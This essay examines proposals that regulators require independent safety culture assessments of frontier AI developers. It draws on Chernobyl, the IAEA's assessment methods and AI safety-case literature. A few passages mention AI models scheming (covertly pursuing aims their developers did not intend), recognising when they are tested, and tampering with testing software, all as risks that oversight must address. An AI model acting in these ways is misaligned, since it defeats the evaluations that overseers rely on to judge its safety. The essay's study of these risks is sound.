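# Independent safety culture assessments as a requirement for AI developers

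## What safety culture means

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as output, speed or profit. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and many other hazardous industries have since adopted it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying the concept to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might have to provide evidence of their safety culture or score well on an independent assessment of it. People who use the term have never quite agreed on what it means. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, lists four definitions in *What is safety culture?* and concedes that none is universal.

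### Where the term came from

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. That August, Soviet experts described the accident to a meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote up the findings in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The test was meant to show that a turbine still spinning after a power failure could drive emergency pumps until diesel generators took over. The station's staff thought this was an electrical matter that did not affect the reactor's safety, so electrical specialists planned and directed the test, and it went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group. INSAG concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as better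 procedures, but it did not define the phrase.

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4, later defined the term. In it, INSAG admitted that there was no consensus on what the term meant, and predicted that managers would respond to any general description of good practice with "But this is what we do already".

In 1992 INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, revised its account of the Chernobyl accident in light of new evidence. Several of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rules. The reactor also had a design fault that the Soviet delegation had not disclosed in 1986. Inserting the control rods from their fully withdrawn position could raise the reactor's power before lowering it. Engineers had discovered the fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said he would correct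 the design, but did not. INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged", but it now found the same deficit of safety culture among the designers, builders and regulators.

That revision is a reason to use the concept with some care. A panel that reasons backwards from a disaster can call almost any failing cultural. In 1986 INSAG mainly criticized the people in the control room, based on an account that left out the faulty control rods.

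### The IAEA definition, phrase by phrase

In 1991, INSAG defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

The IAEA panel used the phrase "characteristics and attitudes" to convey that safety culture is partly structural. It includes clear lines of authority, enough experienced staff and money for equipment, as well as employees' attitudes.

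The definition refers to "organizations and individuals", so safety culture is more than the character of the employees. The Chernobyl accident, for example, can't be attributed to unusual personalities among the operators. Psychologists from a laboratory of the Soviet nuclear ministry compared them with operators at other plants and found a fairly typical, stable group of specialists. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA published with INSAG's 1992 review, described the operators as "no better, but no worse" than their colleagues elsewhere.

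"Overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with other aims. INSAG expected an operator's safety policy to put safety above production and project schedules where necessary. It did not expect operators to eliminate risk, and wrote that some risk inevitably remains and regulators have to accept it.

The difficult part of the definition is the phrase about significance. It means that attention should be proportionate, so a failing coolant pump should get more than a mislabelled cupboard. But somebody has to judge what is significant, and the planners of the Chernobyl test gave it about as much safety attention as they believed it deserved. The definition only works if "significance" means the real stakes rather than the perceived ones, so a good safety culture has to include the habit of finding out what the real stakes are.

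Later definitions of safety culture don't mention nuclear plants, and nothing in them is specific to reactors. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiological protection, reproduces the IAEA's 2016 definition, which refers to "protection and safety" in general. Wasil and colleagues quote a close variant that also mentions behaviours and institutions.

INSAG defines safety culture as something good, so an organisation either has one or lacks one. The Confederation of British Industry's definition, one of those RSSB collects, is "the way we do things around here". In this neutral sense, every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. Assessors need the neutral sense because they have to describe poor cultures too.

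### Climate, management systems, compliance and security

Safety climate is what staff say at a given time about how their employer treats safety, usually in answer to a questionnaire. It can shift within weeks, after redundancies or a change of chief executive, while the underlying habits stay the same. Climate is evidence about culture, and often the cheapest to collect.

A safety management system consists of written procedures, assigned roles, reporting lines and records. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, wrote in his foreword to IAEA (2002) that such systems are essential and that winning the workforce's commitment is equally important. Management systems and safety culture overlap, since INSAG counts the management framework as one of the two components of safety culture. However, a procedure that everyone initials without reading is still part of the management system,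 even though it is evidence of a weak safety culture.

An organization can comply with the law and still have a poor safety culture. Before the Chernobyl test, the operators disconnected the emergency core cooling system and left it off for hours while the reactor ran at half power. The rules did not prohibit this, and the chief engineer had approved it. INSAG, writing for the IAEA in 1992, thought the disconnection had not affected the accident but still took it as a sign of "a poor level of safety culture". Some of those who wrote to the panel had defended the very low power level at which the test began because nothing forbade it. INSAG replied that the staff had changed the test on the spot, when they should have stopped to think. A company can also satisfy its regulator while withholding important information. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what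 AI developers could learn from past disasters, recall that Boeing justified a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner by citing the subsystem's record in a military tanker, although the two versions differed in ways that pilots did not learn about before a series of fatal accidents.

Safety culture is mainly about accidents and errors, while security culture concerns deliberate harm such as theft, sabotage and espionage. The two are easily confused. Wasil and colleagues, for example, say safety culture is commonly assessed in "nuclear security", but then describe assessments by nuclear safety experts and list information security separately. The two can also conflict, because safety improves when many people learn of a mistake, while security staff have reason to limit who learns of a weakness. An AI company might protect its models well against theft and still release them too quickly.

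### Schein's three levels

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see, such as meetings, checklists and the layout of a control room. Espoused values are what the organisation says about itself in policies and speeches. Underlying assumptions are beliefs so familiar that nobody states them, for example that the launch date never moves or that alarms from the test team are usually false.

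The assumptions explain the most and are the hardest to observe. Staff cannot report assumptions on a questionnaire if they do not notice that they hold them. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". An outsider sees only conduct, and several assumptions may fit the same conduct. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, reproduces Schein's advice to look for places where practice conflicts with stated values, and then to ask what drives the practice.

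For example, an assessor who had visited the Soviet reactor programme in 1985 might have found a notice describing the control rod fault and a stated intention to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but no actual restriction. In its reconstruction for the IAEA, INSAG attributed this gap to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The assessor would still have had to know which of the hundreds of gaps in any large organisation to examine.

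### Three hard cases

Safety culture has to include the freedom to raise concerns, meaning that staff can report safety problems without fear of punishment. A company whose staff follow strict procedures out of fear can have excellent records. But INSAG wrote in 1991 that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically", and the IAEA text warns managers against punishing people in ways that encourage them to conceal errors. Staff who stay silent need not be malicious. *Safety culture*, from the engineers' institution IET, describes people who know of a hazard and ignore it because raising it would be unwelcome and would probably change nothing. A company whose staff stay silent handles the dangers its procedures were written to address but learns of others late. That might be tolerable for a mature plant, but not for a technology whose ways of failing are still being discovered.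 INSAG still wanted sanctions for gross negligence and admitted that the balance is delicate.

A company might employ people who worry sincerely about catastrophe but are careless about routine containment. They share passwords, leave a test system connected to the internet, and don't read the logs. INSAG asked individuals for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Under rigour it listed routine matters such as orderliness and "forgoing shortcuts". These employees question a great deal but lack the rigour. Kroll and colleagues describe a real case in which concern about a harm did not prevent it. The developers of an American system for allocating health care were explicitly worried about bias, but they used each patient's past costs to measure illness. Black patients incur lower costs for equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs.

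Kroll and colleagues go further and argue that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. The example of the careless company does not support a claim that strong, because its staff may be right about the catastrophe, and lax containment is one way it could happen. The example does show that people's sincere beliefs are weak evidence about their habits.

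The remaining case is a company with cautious staff who have no power to stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues recount that, before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the seals on the rocket boosters could fail. INSAG would not have described a company like this as having a good culture and bad governance, because in its view safety culture "flows down" from what senior management does, and a judgement of it has to begin at the top. INSAG's view is the more convincing one, because it defines safety culture by the attention that safety issues actually receive, however many employees wish they received more. An average of attitudes across the workforce would therefore make the company's safety culture look better than it is, since the views of the few people who decide on launches matter more than everyone else's.

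### Something an organisation has, or something it is

Organisational theorists disagree about whether culture is something an organisation has, which managers can adjust, or something an organisation is. INSAG took the first view. The 1991 IAEA text makes managers responsible for practices that foster the right attitudes, including training, audits, praise, and incentives that do not depend on output alone. Pidgeon's definition, which RSSB quotes, reflects the second view and describes safety culture as a "constructed system of meaning" through which people understand hazards. On this view, managers also think within that system, so they cannot easily redesign it from outside.

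The managerial view is right that practices change on instruction. A company can stop paying bonuses for speed next month. The opposing view better explains why reforms so often become formalities, because staff interpret each new programme through the assumptions they already hold. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that treat risk management as an end in itself, regardless of whether it reduces risk.

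Both sides can be right about different levels of Schein's scheme. Management can order new artifacts and announce new values, and assumptions may or may not change over the following years. If a law required a good safety culture, a company could show new practices quickly, but changed assumptions would take longer to confirm and be easier to fake.

### Which decisions culture can affect at an AI company

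A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. Wasil and colleagues name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as leading frontier AI developers. Much of these companies' safety work involves judgement under commercial pressure, and culture matters most when no rule determines the answer.

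One such judgement is what to test. A developer cannot try every use of a general-purpose model, so its staff choose which dangers to look for, and they will not look for those they find implausible or embarrassing. Wasil and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so staff can either question a good result or take it at face value. Another judgement is when to release a model. Kroll and colleagues list permanent rush work and a rule of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster that they find throughout the technology sector. A company with these habits sets the release date first and then fits the safety work into the time available.

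Stopping a training run, the long and costly computation that produces a model, is a harder decision because it means giving up something already under way. The Chernobyl operators faced a similar choice when they disabled an automatic shutdown so that they could repeat the test if the first attempt failed. INSAG's 1992 review found that normal procedures allowed this, but the IAEA text criticises how lightly the plant's staff treated disabling protection.

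Safety culture also includes how an organization responds to warnings. Most odd test results and worried messages from junior researchers probably mean nothing, but some may matter. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Wasil and colleagues quote on the Challenger accident, objected to NASA's acceptance of damage to the shuttle's seals. The designers had not expected the damage, and Feynman argued that surviving it on earlier flights was no guarantee about the next one "unless it is completely understood". AI developers do not yet understand their models that well, so a culture that treats each harmless anomaly as reassurance is especially dangerous in their case.

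## The proposal and the argument for it

To learn how a developer treats odd test results, a regulator has to ask about the company as well as the model. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that regulators do this as one part of a scheme they call affirmative safety. The scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that its risks are below a set limit.

### The place of culture in affirmative safety

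The regulator would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each. The developer would then have to present evidence that it stays within those limits. In an illustrative table, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They do not say what period these probabilities cover.

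Some of that evidence is technical and covers how the model behaves in tests, what researchers can learn about its internal workings, and how the developer trained it. The rest is operational and concerns the company. The paper's examples are information security, safety culture and the capacity to respond to emergencies.

The paper covers safety culture in a single paragraph, one sentence of which suggests that companies might have to "provide evidence of their safety culture or receive sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors.

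### A file or a score

If the company supplies the evidence, it chooses what to include. It might send staff surveys, incident records, or the minutes of a meeting at which managers delayed a release. The regulator then decides whether the evidence shows a good culture. If an independent assessor scores the company instead, the assessor chooses which documents to read and whom to interview, and judges the culture. The regulator only has to compare the score with a pass mark.

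Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, weigh a similar choice between fixed rules and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case lets the developer, who usually knows most about the system, choose how to show that it is safe, and it does not tie everyone to practices that soon go out of date. But the regulator has to judge each case afresh and may accept a poor one. A file on culture would have the same merits and faults, except that the developer's knowledge is a weaker reason to let it choose the evidence. A company's engineers know their model better than any outsider does, but they may not notice the assumptions they share with their colleagues.

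Under the proposal, a company would submit a file or a score, but Wasil and colleagues do not say whether the regulator or the company would choose between them. If the company chooses, it can send a file when it expects a low score, so the requirement is only as strict as the easier option.

They also don't set a pass mark or a scale. Their model is the IAEA's assessments of nuclear plants, in which visiting experts observe work, read documents, interview staff and examine past decisions. They describe the visits as a way to review a plant's culture and find improvements, and they don't mention a score. The only thing they say about the assessor is that it should be independent.

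They also do not say what would happen to a company that failed. The closest they come is a comparison with the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency. They agree with NIST that development should stop while risks are unacceptable, and they would like a regulator to judge when risks are unacceptable by reviewing technical evidence alongside evidence about culture and security. On this reading, a low score would count against a company but would not necessarily stop its development work.

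A regulator would still have to work out how to relate a culture score to a limit such as 1 in 100,000, since there is no accepted way to turn interviews about management into a probability. It could make culture a separate requirement that a company must meet whatever its test results, or it could use the score to decide how far to trust those results. The second use fits better with the definition of a safety case given by Buhl and colleagues, who insist that a safety case must be about outcomes for a particular system and that a good process is not enough. Under that definition, a good culture cannot show that a model is safe, but it can make the evidence for its safety more believable.

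### Related proposals

David Manheim had made a broader case for safety culture in a 2023 preprint, which he summarised in *Safety culture for AI is important*. He argued that where people do not care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, citing car companies that cheat on emissions tests. Where people do care, audits and standards can help them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that audits will create a safety culture, because it implies that the culture has to come first. Manheim did see one near-term use for auditing careless companies, which is to make their carelessness common knowledge.

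Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and recommended one of their own. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models, the company's security and its governance, including whether it has adequate risk management and a safety culture. They are more specific than Wasil's group about who would do the audits, suggesting that accredited private bodies could. They are hardly more specific about what happens if a company fails. States would have to pause a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but the treaty sets no penalty for a poor safety culture alone. At a minimum, they say, the audits would increase transparency and so put pressure on developers.

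The most detailed argument comes from a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend, because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances). For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months trying to find flaws in the safety case.

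One of their counter-arguments is that no developer can justify deploying a system capable of severe harm with evidence about the product alone. They describe four ways in which such a case can fail:

- The developer updates the model, and the old test results no longer apply to it.
- The testing software is faulty, or the model has tampered with it.
- Nobody has the authority to resist commercial pressure to weaken the controls.
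- The people who wrote the case lack the competence or the culture to get it right.

Barrett and colleagues ask for competent safety staff, learning from incidents, reporting without blame, and a lasting commitment to putting safety ahead of delivery. They write that a safety case without these lacks "a reliable human foundation".

They did not examine DeepMind's culture and do not say that it is bad. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to approve a release or had published it as research, and a research paper need not describe its authors' employer. Their main argument for organisational evidence is that aviation, car-making, nuclear power and medical devices all require it. That is a good reason to take the idea seriously, but it does not show how much safer the requirement made those industries.

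The agreement among these works is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors belong to a small, interconnected group. Manheim thanks Simeon Campos, who co-wrote *Affirmative safety*, for comments on his preprint. Scholefield and colleagues cite both Manheim and Wasil's group, and thank David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Affirmative safety*. The DeepMind review lists SaferAI, Campos's organisation, among its authors' affiliations.

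### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument for a requirement step by step. It needs four premises:

1. A developer's safety culture changes the chance of a catastrophe.
2. Tests of the developer's models do not reveal its safety culture.
3. An outsider can measure the culture well enough to act on the result.
4. Making a good result a condition of building or releasing models improves the culture, and not only its appearance.

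The argument fails if any one of its claims is false. If culture made no difference, or if model tests already revealed it, a regulator would have no reason to require an assessment. Whether an outsider can measure culture depends largely on whether scores predict accidents. Whether a requirement would improve culture depends on how companies respond when scores have consequences. The claims about catastrophe and model tests can be examined without settling either question.

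### Culture and the chance of a catastrophe

Much of the evidence that culture matters comes from studies of disasters. Kroll and colleagues describe Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would damage the bank's bond portfolio. The department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the run that followed destroyed it. The test had correctly identified the danger, but it failed to protect the bank because the organisation did not want the result.

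An AI developer could do much the same. A team might find that a model helps with a dangerous task, managers might decide that the test was unrealistic, and the team might then design one less likely to show a danger. Each step might be defensible, since some tests are unrealistic. Culture affects whether the people involved judge the test honestly or start from the conclusion they need.

A well-known weakness of cases like this is that investigators choose them because they ended badly, and rarely look for banks that had similar habits and survived. Researchers have also studied high-reliability organisations, which keep a strong safety record despite imperfect equipment. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations tend to treat small irregularities as information, value maintenance, and investigate failures more to improve the system than to find a culprit. But researchers picked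 them for their success, so this work has the same selection problem in reverse. Both bodies of research suggest that culture matters, but neither shows how large the effect is.

It is harder still for AI, because no developer has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind affirmative safety is meant to prevent, so nobody can compare the cultures of companies that did with those of companies that did not. Kroll's group also points out that all studies of risk reduction are limited because the absence of accidents does not prove safety, even though an accident proves a failure.

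Lessons from reactors may not carry over to AI unchanged. In *Safety culture for AI is important*, Manheim observes that people pay more attention to risks they are constantly exposed to, or that could hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall on other people. Safety cultures elsewhere also rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known hazards better than unknown ones, and on agreement about what the hazards are, which the AI field lacks. These differences suggest that good safety cultures will be uncommon among AI developers, but not that culture makes no difference. If only some companies build a good one, knowing which ones have done so becomes more valuable.

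A company's culture can only affect risks that depend on its own decisions. It cannot prevent a catastrophe caused by a less careful rival, or one that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Within those limits, the premise is very plausible, and I would put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it makes no difference whether a company wants to hear bad news. But a regulator deciding how much cost to impose would want to know how large the effect is, which the evidence from disasters does not show.

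### What model tests leave out

Imagine two companies, A and B, that submit identical test results for similar models, with a pass on every test. At both companies, an employee had earlier reported a failed test, and engineers fixed the fault and reran the test. At A, the employee's manager thanked her. At B, the manager took her off the project and cut her bonus because the report had delayed the release.

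The results don't distinguish the two developers, because they describe only the models, which behave alike. The difference will show later, because B's staff have learned that reporting a problem can hurt the person who reports it. The next person to see a failed test may decide that it was probably a glitch and not report it.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and that each company's tests detect such a flaw 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. Suppose also that staff pass on a bad result 95 per cent of the time at A and 50 per cent at B. A flawed model then gets a clean report with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24 at A and 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 at B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is 0.024/0.924, or about 2.6 per cent, at A. At B it is more than twice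 as high, at 0.06/0.96, or about 6.3 per cent.

One response is to let outsiders run the tests. If B's staff could not suppress a result, the remaining risk in this example would fall to about 2.2 per cent at both companies, lower than A achieved with its good culture. Independent testing is probably a better remedy than a culture assessment for any danger that outsiders know how to test for.

Outside testers can only run the tests they think of. Employees notice things in their daily work that no test was designed to find, and a regulator hears about those only if somebody speaks up. Developers also change their models between major releases, so an outside tester's results may describe a version that is no longer in use. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute, which itself tests models, as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system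 as safe.

Barrett and colleagues go further, writing that systems able to cause severe harm typically need evidence that their probability of failure is around one in a billion, and that no known method can provide this evidence by testing a system only from the outside. This is a strong argument against relying on tests but a weaker one for assessing culture, because interviews and surveys can't establish a probability that low either.

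Test results reveal little about a company's culture, but the way it tests can provide some evidence. Barrett's team found that nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, whether a model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. Such a narrow set might be a sign of haste, but signs like this are ambiguous. DeepMind's researchers had admitted that some of their thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary", and the reviewers thought that proper checks on competence should have caught this sort of problem. The admission could equally be a sign of candour, which is part of a good safety culture. An assessor would have to ask the people who wrote it to know which interpretation is right.

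### Safeguards and incentives

One objection is that technical safeguards matter more than attitudes. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon, or if its controls hold, the staff's beliefs matter little. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues cite the case as a failure of ordinary controls, and a critic could say that Knight needed a better release process rather than a better culture.

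Safeguards for AI are still immature and depend heavily on the people who run them. This is a better reply than calling the failure cultural because somebody had to decide how good the release process would be, which would make every engineering fault a fault of culture. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and few formal guarantees for frontier systems. The simplest safety argument, that a model is too weak to do serious harm, also becomes untenable as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that their safeguards are effective, and staff have to maintain those safeguards and report when they fail. Culture will matter less if engineers develop safeguards that work whatever the staff do.

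The other half of the objection is that people respond to pay, promotion and deadlines, so a regulator who wants safer conduct should change those. This is largely right, but it applies to measuring attitudes, not to assessing culture in the IAEA's sense, which includes how managers reward people. An assessor who looked at whose bonus was cut at company B would be examining an incentive. Fines or liability could also change incentives directly, and a regulator might reasonably try them first. But they work best after harm has occurred and someone has traced its cause, and they are less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

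### Culture and engineering

Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues object to engineers' habit of treating culture as a tool, like an operating system that a company can install. In their view, culture affects which safety actions people consider possible and legitimate, but it does not carry those actions out. For example, culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a disaster.

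This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to substitute a good culture score for engineering. It is less serious for affirmative safety, which also requires technical evidence. The problem also suggests what evidence of culture a regulator should want. An agreement made in advance about what will stop a release would be more informative than a record that the company appointed an official critic. Kroll's group reports experiments in which assigned dissenters had little effect when their dissent was not authentic.

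Large technology companies already make agreements of this kind about keeping their services running, as part of site reliability engineering. They set a limit on acceptable failure, called an error budget, and may delay new features when a service exceeds it. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and they have to account for it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues attribute the success of this arrangement to leaders who committed in advance to putting a reputation for reliability ahead of the pressure to release software.

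A company has a commercial reason to make that commitment, because customers leave when a service keeps failing. Its reasons to guard against a rare catastrophe are weaker, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Kroll's group concludes that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation must bind the company. The group does not propose a culture score, and its warning about installing culture applies to such a score. But its argument supports asking a developer to show who can stop a release and whether anyone has done so.

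### Competition between companies

The hardest objection to answer is that racing between companies outweighs the safety culture of any one of them. A careful developer that delays a model may lose customers, investors and staff to a careless one, whose model is released anyway. The careful developer may also foresee this and hurry. Kroll and colleagues themselves write that even well-designed practices fail when the economy around them rewards speed.

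Some carelessness saves no useful time. Company B still had a failed test after it punished the employee, and a company can read its logs and protect its passwords without falling behind its competitors. But care does slow a company down in the decisions that matter most, such as whether to delay a release by three months. On those decisions, the objection is largely correct about voluntary efforts, because a company that improves its culture alone bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit.

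That is an argument for a requirement that binds all the competitors, because a company would lose less by waiting if its rivals had to meet the same standard. A requirement in one country could stop its own developers from neglecting safety to get ahead of one another, but it would do little to change their competition with foreign developers. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty partly because competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and they think it would have to include both the United States and China to be effective.

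## How a safety culture assessment is carried out

Any safety culture requirement, whether in national law or a treaty, needs a method for assessing companies. Wasil and colleagues modelled their method on outside experts' visits to nuclear plants. They refer readers for details to the IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), although that manual is for organisations that want to assess themselves. The IAEA has a separate manual for outside assessors, the *OSART Independent Safety Culture Assessment (ISCA) Guidelines* (2016).

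The IAEA designed self-assessment to help an organisation learn about itself. It says the results are not quantitative "in a way that permits construction of a performance index", and one pitfall it names is treating them as "a report card for comparison with others". A regulator who wants companies to earn high scores therefore has to add scoring, which the IAEA's method rejects.

### The IAEA's services

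The IAEA sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to a nuclear power plant to review how the plant is run. The agency's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) describe this as peer review, and culture is only one of its subjects. A plant can request a short culture assessment as an extra module, according to *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety*, the IAEA's overview of its services.

An independent safety culture assessment (ISCA) covers only culture. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, an assessment usually takes two to three weeks and requires at least two safety culture experts, with more for larger organisations. A nuclear licence holder may request one at any stage, from design to decommissioning.

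An ISCA is independent in that the assessors come from outside the organisation. But the organisation asks for the visit, the team discusses its findings with senior managers throughout, and the IAEA describes the purpose as forming "an agreed view" of the culture. A regulator deciding whether to let a company release a model would need the assessors' view even if the company's managers disputed it.

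In a self-assessment, the organisation's own staff carry out the assessment, usually with outside help the first time. International nuclear standards call for both self-assessments and independent assessments. The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), a draft safety guide with the same title as the overview of services, repeats an existing requirement that senior managers regularly commission assessments of their organisation's safety culture. Its definition of an independent assessment, written for management systems, allows an organisation to assess itself if the assessors do not take part in the work they assess. An assessment by an AI company's internal audit department could meet that definition.

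### Choosing the traits

Assessors need a description of a good culture to compare a real one with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out nine traits in a policy statement in 2011:

- leaders' safety values and actions
- problem identification and resolution
- personal accountability
- work processes
- continuous learning
- an environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communication
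- a respectful work environment
- a questioning attitude

The IAEA's *Culture for Safety* lists five broader characteristics that the agency has long used: safety is a clearly recognised value, leadership for safety is clear, accountability for safety is clear, safety is integrated into all activities, and safety is "learning-driven".

The 2025 draft guide has a new set, based on a model that the IAEA developed with the NRC and nuclear industry bodies to reconcile their lists. The 2020 version of that model has ten traits: individual responsibility, questioning attitude, communication, leader responsibility, decision making, work environment, continuous learning, problem identification and resolution, raising concerns, and work planning. World Nuclear News reported that the IAEA intended the model for other facilities as well as power plants.

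The new traits may have less authority than their inclusion in a safety standard suggests. In November 2025 the IAEA accepted Japan's request to move the traits from an appendix, which has the same status as the main text, to an annex, which does not. Japan had argued that the traits were "textbook-like descriptions" with no recommendations on how to put them into practice.

Each trait has more specific attributes for assessors to look for. Under decision making, for example, the IAEA expects people to choose prudent options over merely permitted ones, and to establish that an action is safe before taking it. Under leader responsibility, it expects rewards and sanctions to encourage safe behaviour.

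### Preparing the assessment

Senior managers and the assessment team first agree on the scope, including whether to cover contractors and head office. They also explain the exercise to staff and involve any unions. For a self-assessment of a whole organisation, the IAEA recommends a team of 8 to 12 people drawn from all levels and functions, with at least one specialist in safety culture. The team needs training because the work requires knowledge of psychology and sociology, which most nuclear engineers have not studied.

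Insiders know the organisation, its people and its jargon, but they share its biases. Outsiders don't share those biases, but they know the organisation less well, and a company can more easily mislead them about what is normal. The IAEA suggests including independent assessors in the first few self-assessments to reduce bias. For an independent assessment, a regulator could let the outside team question a few insiders about what the documents mean, without giving those insiders a say in the findings.

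The IAEA also tells organisers to stress that the assessment is not an audit, because people become defensive when they think someone is looking for faults. An assessor whose report could block a release cannot honestly offer that reassurance. Promises of confidentiality would still help individual employees, but their managers would know that the findings could delay or stop the release.

### Collecting the evidence

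The IAEA uses five methods: document review, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. It insists on using several because each has weaknesses that another can partly correct.

Document review can start before the visit. Assessors read policies, performance data and investigations of past events to learn how the organisation intends to behave. They can later check whether staff know that the written guidance exists. Copied text is also informative, because a plant that adopts another organisation's procedure almost unchanged may never have made it part of its own work. But the review takes a lot of time, and documents written to satisfy outsiders may not show what people inside the organisation think.

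Assessors can use a questionnaire to ask everyone in the organisation the same questions and let them answer anonymously. The results can show whether managers and technicians see the organisation differently, and repeating the questionnaire shows change over time. Good questions are hard to write, so the IAEA advises organisations to use a professionally validated questionnaire, such as its own Safety Culture Perception Questionnaire. The IAEA also warns that scores can seem more precise than they are and may identify symptoms rather than causes.

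Interviews can reveal some of those causes. In a semi-structured interview, the assessor asks general questions on set topics, such as how the plant makes operational safety decisions. In an unstructured interview, the assessor asks very little and notes what the interviewee chooses to talk about and what they avoid. Interviews are not anonymous, though, and employees may be guarded if they think the interviewer represents management.

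Focus groups show how colleagues talk about safety in front of one another. A dominant participant or a senior manager can distort the discussion, but the distortion is also evidence about the culture. For example, technicians may stop talking whenever the head of operations speaks, which separate interviews might not reveal.

Finally, assessors watch people at work and in meetings. They record who speaks, what gets attention and how people treat one another. The IAEA warns that people behave differently when they are watched, and that observers tend to notice problems in their own specialism and generalise from too few cases. Assessors who see something that could create unsafe conditions report it immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

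### From evidence to findings

The assessors analyse the results of each method separately before combining them. This stops an early impression, such as one from a memorable interview, from biasing how they interpret the other results. They then look for patterns and contradictions across the methods and gather more evidence if they need it.

The IAEA separates describing what the culture is from judging what it should be. Suppose 90 per cent of staff at a plant agree in a questionnaire that they can raise concerns, but the plant's records contain only a dozen concerns from the past year, nearly all from one department. In interviews, staff in other departments say they would speak up about anything serious but cannot remember doing so. In the meetings assessors attend, the chair moves on quickly when someone expresses a doubt.

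The assessors would first describe what they found, for example that most staff believe they may raise concerns but seldom do, and that they have a high threshold for what counts as serious. They would then compare this finding with the framework and call it a weakness in raising concerns. If they had started with the framework and the questionnaire, they might have recorded a strength.

The report sets out strengths and areas for improvement. In a self-assessment, the team presents the findings to management and then to the rest of the staff, who ideally help draw up the action plan. The IAEA warns that managers may explain away unwelcome results, use them to assign blame, or respond with more training and longer procedures when the findings concern their own conduct.

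The IAEA recommends a follow-up 6 to 18 months after a self-assessment and a full assessment typically every two to three years. It usually returns 18 to 24 months after an ISCA to review progress on its recommendations.

When inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find a performance problem at a nuclear plant, they can record which aspect of the plant's work or culture contributed most to it. The NRC looks for aspects that recur, rather than giving each plant an overall mark for its culture. If a plant's performance deteriorates badly enough, inspectors may assess its safety culture directly, using interviews, focus groups, observation and documents.

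### How answers become a score

A regulator that wanted a score would probably start with the questionnaire, because its answers are already numbers. Staff typically rate statements such as "I can report a problem without harming my career" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The analyst reverses the scores for negative statements, so that a higher number always means a better culture, and averages the answers for each trait. Some analysts instead report the percentage of staff who answered 4 or 5, called the favourable share.

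An average does not show whether people agree. The organisational psychologists Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed an index of agreement within a group in 1984. For a single question, it is:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²_E

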